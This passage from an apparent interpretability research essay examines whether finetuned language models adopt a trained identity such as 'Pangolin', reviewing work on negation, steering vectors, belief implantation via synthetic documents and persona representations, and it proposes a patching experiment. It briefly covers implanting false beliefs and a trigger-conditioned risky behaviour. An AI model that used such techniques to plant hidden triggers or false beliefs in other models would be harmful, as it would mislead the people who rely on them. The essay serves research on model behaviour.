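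Marks and colleagues wrote before these experiments, but their position can accommodate the results if the stories leave P(h) unchanged and instead change the network's predictions about what a helpful character does. In a later conversation, P(y | x, h) for a helpful character would then be higher for replies about bees. Marks and colleagues accept that a network can learn about the Assistant from statements, and that post-training can teach the Assistant things no character in pretraining knew, such as the syntax Anthropic uses for calling tools. They also don't claim that their model explains everything an AI assistant does.

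This reply seems right, but it makes the model less informative. If training can attach any habit to any kind of character, selecting among characters learned in pretraining is only part of what training does. The preliminary result about AI characters also complicates Marks and colleagues' recommendation to add stories about admirable AIs to the training data. If stories about admirable humans work about as well, it matters less that the role models are AIs.

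A commenter under the post by Marks and colleagues objected more broadly that the model could have been used to explain the opposite findings equally well. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so it would also have been easy to explain why training on such code did *not* make a language model malicious. The reply was that this code looked deliberately bad, and that the opposite result with the bird names would have been harder to explain. The commenter disputed the point about the code but largely conceded the one about the birds.

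The objection also applies to the stories to some extent, because if the Assistant had ignored them, one could have said that they weren't about the Assistant. Predictions made in advance would be more convincing, and another commenter described an experiment that would allow them. Documents describe John, who likes football, Renaissance art and going to the beach, and Sam, who likes basketball, Dutch painting and going to the beach. Researchers then train the Assistant to like the beach, without naming anyone, and see whether it prefers football or basketball. The persona selection model predicts that its preference will depend on how common each character is in the documents.

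### Training on denials

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) describes another way a model can adopt a claim or behaviour without good reason. Models trained on documents that flag a claim as false often came to treat it as true, and the effect extended to behaviours.

This is a problem for any test that trains a model on statements about who it isn't. Suppose researchers train a model on documents about Pangolin, then on thousands of statements that it is not Pangolin, and it answers the plain weather question in German. This result would not rule out identity as the cause, because the model may have learned from the denials that it *is* Pangolin. The researchers could check by asking the model who it is, though a model's statement about its name is limited evidence of what it believes.

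It would be safer to train the model on a positive statement, such as that it is Heron and answers in English, without ever mentioning Pangolin. The documents saying that Claude never reward hacks mostly worked, perhaps because they also described what Claude does instead.

Questions about remote consequences could show whether a model has adopted a false claim of this kind or only linked two words. For instance, Slocum and colleagues taught a model that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, then asked it to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Researchers could train a model on documents saying that Pangolin never answers in German, then ask it which country Latent should launch Pangolin in first. If it recommends Germany because of the language, it has probably adopted the claim.

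### Denials in a prompt

Putting "You are not Pangolin" in a prompt is less likely to give a model a lasting false belief than training it on documents. Slocum and colleagues found that a model would use a false claim from its system prompt in its work, but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on documents containing such claims usually defended them, unless the claims were absurd. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. On simple questions, the model acted on the false fact without citing the prompt only 9% of the time. When it used a false fact, it nearly always cited the prompt as the source.

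But models also misread denials in prompts. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their original answer, such as "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of the cases where they had answered correctly without the "not". They did so more often when they had been more confident of that answer. If this carries over to identities, a denial will work worst on the models that have learned Pangolin's description best.

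Forbidding something by name can backfire. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases in which a model used a word that the prompt had told it to avoid. In just over a quarter of them, naming the word had made the model more likely to use it. One of the prompts denying that GPT-4o was ChatGPT may have had the same effect.

Base models may be especially unreliable with negated statements. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that the internal states of two base models perfectly distinguished true negated statements from false ones, but the models used this information poorly in their answers, and one tended to get the statements backwards. Post-training corrected the problem. The original Pangolin experiments used base models, so a German reply to "You are not Pangolin" would have been hard to interpret.

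With newer models, it could help to add a control prompt such as "You are not a pirate. What's the weather like today?" and count how often the reply sounds like a pirate's. If the model also ignores the "not" in this prompt, a German reply to the Pangolin prompt is weak evidence about Pangolin in particular. If the model answers the pirate prompt normally but keeps replying in German when told it is not Pangolin, name association becomes a much better explanation.

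## Evidence from inside the network

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer to predict the next token. In open-weight models, researchers can read and change these numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations to see how the output changes. Patching means copying activations from one run of the model into another to find which ones encode the difference between two prompts.

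If name association is right, training on documents about Pangolin should change the network's computation at the tokens of "Pangolin", and this change should lead to German output whatever the word's role in the sentence. Self-identification requires a representation of the current speaker that includes Pangolin's traits, which should be active even when the Assistant answers a question with no name in it. Third-party prediction requires a similar representation, but only when the prompt calls for Pangolin's reply. Transfer by resemblance should work through features that Pangolin shares with the Assistant, such as being a chatbot. Finetuning might also push the model a little towards German on every input, regardless of the name or the speaker.

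Even if a network stored the fact about German at the name's tokens, that would not be enough to establish name association, because a model that predicts Pangolin's reply also has to look up what Pangolin does.

### Adding one vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues found evidence for a general shift. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. One task was to choose risky or safe options, as in Betley and colleagues' study. In another, the model learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and had to identify the city. In a third, it saw the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless codename and had to describe the function.

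The researchers recorded the vector that the extra matrices added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson and Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so they lay along almost the same line. Adding a vector in this direction to the original model also produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably than finetuning. Vectors trained from scratch worked as well as LoRA or better on all three tasks. For the model trained to be cautious, the tokens most closely aligned with the direction included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

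Wang and colleagues conclude that finetuning often amounts to adding a constant vector. This is convincing for the risk task, but cosine similarity ignores length, so it would still be close to 1 if the extra matrices added a long vector at a codename and a very short one elsewhere. When the researchers trained vectors directly, they added them only at the codename's tokens for the cities and functions, and only at the last token before the answer for the risk task. Because the researchers chose these positions, the results show that a vector there is enough, but not that ordinary finetuning works this way.

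If training on Pangolin's description added a constant "German" vector to every input, the model would lean towards German whatever name or identity it was given, which would count against both self-identification and name association. A vector added only at "Pangolin" would fit name association. The original experiment's results seem to require something like this name-specific vector, since it is hard to see how one constant vector could make a model recite a phrase as Quokka and give antonyms as Raccoon.

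But a constant vector can sometimes produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. In a fourth task, the model had to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. Adding the same vector at the final token of every prompt achieved almost perfect accuracy on new examples. The vector may have changed the final token's attention so that it picked up something related to risk from the trigger, if there was one. When the researchers restored the original model's attention queries at that token, the trigger stopped working. So finding a constant vector in a Pangolin-trained model would not show that the name is irrelevant.

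Imran and colleagues suggest that training moves a chatbot's name close to its description in embedding space. The codename results also suggest that a name can come to work like the thing it stands for without moving towards it. The trained vectors had very low similarity to the direction from the codename to the real city or function, and repeated training runs produced quite different vectors.

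### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 finetuned models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents, with the originals. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then translated the result into tokens. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the finetuning data, depending on the model and type of training. GPT-5 identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases when it had this information and could ask the models five questions, compared with 39% when it had 50 questions but not the information.

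They also tested whether the shift has any effect. If δ is the average difference and P projects onto it, they replaced the finetuned model's activations with

h̃ = P·h_original + (I − P)·h_finetuned,

which undoes the change along δ and leaves everything else alone. The model became worse at predicting its training documents, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary web text. The researchers therefore regard the shift as a form of overfitting.

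A model finetuned only on documents about Pangolin would probably have a shift of this kind, which could explain a German reply to a plain question. Mixing in even one web page for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with two web pages for every document, steering with the difference had hardly any effect. In the smallest Llama model, though, mixing also weakened the implanted facts.

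In Berglund and colleagues' experiment, mixing four parts web text with one part chatbot documents reduced accuracy only a little. If GPT-3 responded to mixing as these newer models do, a general shift can't explain most of its success with named chatbots.

### Where a network stores a new fact

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, traced a simpler kind of out-of-context reasoning. They finetuned OLMo-7b on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then asked which language people speak in John Doe's city. To find the parts of the network that stored the new fact, they gave each component C a score of

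I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R,

where R measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer, W_C is the component's original weights and W′_C its finetuned weights. A high score means that updating this component alone would make the correct answer more likely. The highest scores were at the tokens of "John Doe", in the early and middle layers. Later layers, at the last token of the prompt, then turned Tokyo into Japanese.

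When the new fact was the second step, the late layers at the last token stored the useful information instead. For example, a model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and then had to name the mayor of the city with the Sensoji temple. Feng and colleagues confirmed this by keeping some layers at their original weights during finetuning. The table gives the average rank of the correct answer among the options, where 0 is best.

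| Layers left unchanged | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

With either group of layers unchanged, the models still recalled the new facts perfectly but could no longer use them in one of the two positions.

This suggests an easy experiment with chatbots. A model told "You are Pangolin" first uses the new fact that Pangolin answers in German, then its existing knowledge of how to write German. A Qwen model that has read new documents about Qwen and gets a plain question first uses the old fact that it is Qwen, then what it learned from the documents. If behaviours work like these facts, leaving the early layers unchanged should mostly harm the model's response to an assigned name, and leaving the late layers unchanged should mostly harm its ability to apply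 documents to itself. The two abilities would then depend on different parts of the network, and training could produce one without the other.

Feng and colleagues also found that the order of training matters. They invented a rule by which living in a city implies a link with a particular animal. Models could apply the rule to new people if they had learned the facts before the implications, or both together, but did much worse if all the implications came first. They propose that a model can learn to extract a fact from its weights only when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. Transplanting the weight changes from the later stage of training into a model with different facts improved the average rank of the matching implications from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 for a control.

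This could explain why demonstrations by other chatbots doubled GPT-3's accuracy in the Pangolin experiments. A model trained first on Oryx's description and then on Oryx's replies in French can learn how to turn a description into a reply. If so, putting all the demonstrations before the descriptions should remove much of the benefit.

How a model represents a fact before finetuning may also matter. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls a fact "inert" if the model can recall it but can't use it to generalise in a given task. One test is whether a model that has learned to pair Paris with "crab" also gives "crab" for Munich. A linear probe's accuracy on the relevant facts before finetuning predicted generalisation better than the model's recall did. "I am Qwen" may be inert in some chat models, which give the right name when asked but don't connect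 it with what they read about Qwen. Researchers could predict whether a model will make this connection by probing for the name during ordinary conversations before training the model on documents.

### The Assistant and the characters it plays

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found no sign that networks store information about the Assistant in a special way, which would make self-identification easier to detect. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B conversations in which the user and the Assistant took turns describing characters, and trained probes to read each character's trait, such as patience or bravery. The model represented the current character and the previous one in two distinct ways, which they call slots. In some conversations the Assistant described itself instead ("Me: I wake at dawn without alarms"). Its traits appeared in the same slots as other characters' traits,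 and two larger models didn't treat self-descriptions differently either.

Bogdan and Lindsey count this as evidence against a special role for information about the model itself. But the researchers wrote the self-descriptions, and some, such as waking at dawn, are implausible for a chat model. The model may have treated "Me" as another character in the game. The probes tested for traits, so they could also have missed a separate marker of whose traits they were, like the own-role marker that Li, Li and colleagues found.

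The study also found that the previous character's traits were easy to decode from the activations, but the model didn't use that copy of the information to answer questions such as whether anyone in the story was tall. So if a probe found "answers in German" at the start of the Assistant's reply, that wouldn't show that the model acts on it.

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. finds that the Assistant is special. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. Then, either as the Assistant or as one of the characters, it judged whether it had written each summary. The further a character's activations were from the Assistant's, the less often the Assistant said it had written that character's summaries (r = −0.88).

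For the most distinctive characters, distance from their own activations was a poor guide. What best predicted their claims was

ΔH = H_Assistant(text) − H_character(text),

where H is the model's average uncertainty about the next token as it reads the summary. As a pirate, for instance, the model tended to claim text that it was more certain about as a pirate than as the Assistant. Asvin G. tried replacing the Assistant in this formula with each of the 22 characters. The Assistant was still among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.

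Steering along a direction related to this uncertainty moved the probability that the model claimed to have written a summary from about 0.99 to about 0.05, whether the model or a human had written it. Most of the effect came from tokens before the summary. Asvin G. could not identify the full mechanism and describes as speculative the idea that the model weighs each character against the Assistant.

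If the model still uses the Assistant as a reference point while playing a pirate, it may also do so after the prompt "You are Pangolin". That would fit playing a part better than a complete change of identity. But the experiment tests text recognition, and a model could use the Assistant as a standard of comparison without having any belief about its own identity.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied role play more directly using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Gemma-3-4B-IT replied as the Assistant, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story. Features for the Assistant's habits, such as offering help, were active in 81.8% of Assistant samples on average and 56.6% of role-play samples, but in at most 2.2% of stories.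 A feature for validating the user's feelings was active in almost every sample from all four characters. A feature for being Gemma, a language model made by Google, was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the character.

Suppressing certain narrative features also made the model drop its character and talk like the Assistant, and strengthening them had the opposite effect. Danilov and colleagues measured this along the line from the average Assistant activation to the average role-play activation. At the layer where each feature had its largest effect, the gap between strengthening and suppressing it was 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations beyond what random features would produce (Glass's d from 0.8 to 3.5). In a separate control, none of the 150 random directions made the model go back to talking like the Assistant. The main findings also held in Llama-3.1-8B. However, the feature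 labels depend partly on another language model's judgement.

Two of the narrative features are active mainly when the model is immersed in a character. They were active in most role-play samples and in all the requested stories, but in only 7.7% and 4.3% of Assistant samples. If they are active when a Pangolin-trained model answers in German, the model is probably playing a character; otherwise, a change in the Assistant itself becomes more plausible. The test may not be very sensitive, because one of the features was active in only 45% of samples for the English teacher, the character most like the Assistant, and Pangolin may be even more like the Assistant. A made-up chatbot that no document describes would be a useful comparison.

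The near absence of Assistant features in stories is also a problem for one version of transfer by resemblance. *Story Imprinting* found that the Assistant picks up habits from story characters, so the resemblance behind that transfer probably doesn't lie in these features.

### Believing the description and believing the identity

Slocum and colleagues use three measures of how deeply a model holds a belief. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning a false baking temperature. Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge. To test this, the researchers warned models that they had just been finetuned on something false, asked them to criticise texts that made the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. The third measure is whether the model internally represents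 the claim as it represents true statements.

Researchers taught 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Beliefs taught through documents mostly passed the first two tests, apart from the absurd ones. A model can evidently hold a belief in one task and not in another. One trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

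Probes trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted claims as true, whether the claims came from documents or from a system prompt. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes on these and 20 claims they had not implanted. Each probe had to classify a claim left out of its training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event from after the model's knowledge cutoff. They may have partly relied on quirks of the synthetic documents, such as their many words for surprise, so their success doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the claims.

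All these claims are about the world. So is "Pangolin answers in German", which is easy to implant because nothing the model learned earlier contradicts it. "I am Pangolin" should be harder to implant because it contradicts what most chat models learned about themselves in post-training. A model could therefore pass all three tests for the description but fail them all for the identity, so passing them for the description is no evidence of self-identification.

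The first two measures, generality and robustness, are easy to adapt to identity. Researchers could test generality with the question about the 100,000-token report. To test robustness, they could have a second model repeatedly tell the first that it is really Qwen, then check whether the first model keeps its name and continues to answer in German.

The internal measure is harder to adapt. "I am Pangolin" may be true in the Assistant's turn and false in the user's, and the output of a probe trained on facts about the world may not reflect who is speaking. A prompt that assigns the identity would also make the test unreliable, because system prompts made false claims register as true on the standard probes. "You are Pangolin" could have the same effect on "I am Pangolin" in a model that was only role-playing.

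### A patching experiment

A better test would change the representation of the speaker and see which traits change with it. Suppose researchers train Qwen3-32B on documents about two chatbots, mixed with a lot of web text. One chatbot, Pangolin, answers in German and can read 64,000 tokens at once, while the other, Heron, answers in French and can read a million. The documents also report that Alibaba has renamed Qwen3-32B "Pangolin", which gives the model some basis for applying Pangolin's description to itself. They state the renaming in both word orders because of the reversal curse.

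The researchers put everyday questions to the model after "You are Pangolin" and again after "You are Heron". At the tokens just before the reply, they average the difference between the two sets of activations to get a direction d. Then they ask, after "You are Heron", whether the model can read a 100,000-token report in one go, and patch in Pangolin's value along d:

h̃ = h_Heron + P(h_Pangolin − h_Heron), with P = dd^T / ‖d‖².

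None of the questions used to find d concerned the length of a report. If d encodes only a language, the model should answer in German that it can read the report, but if d encodes the speaker's identity, it should answer in German that the report is too long.

A representation of just the word "Pangolin" might also lead the model to recall both facts. The researchers should therefore repeat the patch with a direction taken from "My colleague uses Pangolin" and "My colleague uses Heron". Finally, they should ask both questions with no name in the prompt and restore the original model's values along the first direction.

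| Explanation | Patch from "You are Pangolin" | Patch from "My colleague uses Pangolin" | Original values restored, no name in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name association | German, perhaps with the 64,000-token limit | The same | No German to remove |
| Third-party prediction | German and the limit | Little change | No German to remove |
| Self-identification | German and the limit | Little change | German and the limit both disappear |
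| Transfer by resemblance | Little change | Little change | German may disappear, but the limit was never there |
| General shift | Little change | Little change | German remains unless the shift is undone at every token |

The last column is the only one that separates self-identification from third-party prediction, and it is the hardest to get right. Danilov and colleagues found that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to, because other features carried the same information and the model could work it out again from other tokens. Researchers would therefore need to restore values at several layers and at all the tokens between the question and the reply. Even then, if the model still replied in German, that would be weak evidence against self-identification. They should also try directions taken from the difference between random pairs of activations,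 as Minder, Dumas and colleagues did, to check that the patch isn't just disrupting the model.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Wang and colleagues mention Pangolin only as background, Feng and colleagues used people and cities, and Danilov and colleagues gave their model its characters in prompts instead of training it on descriptions.
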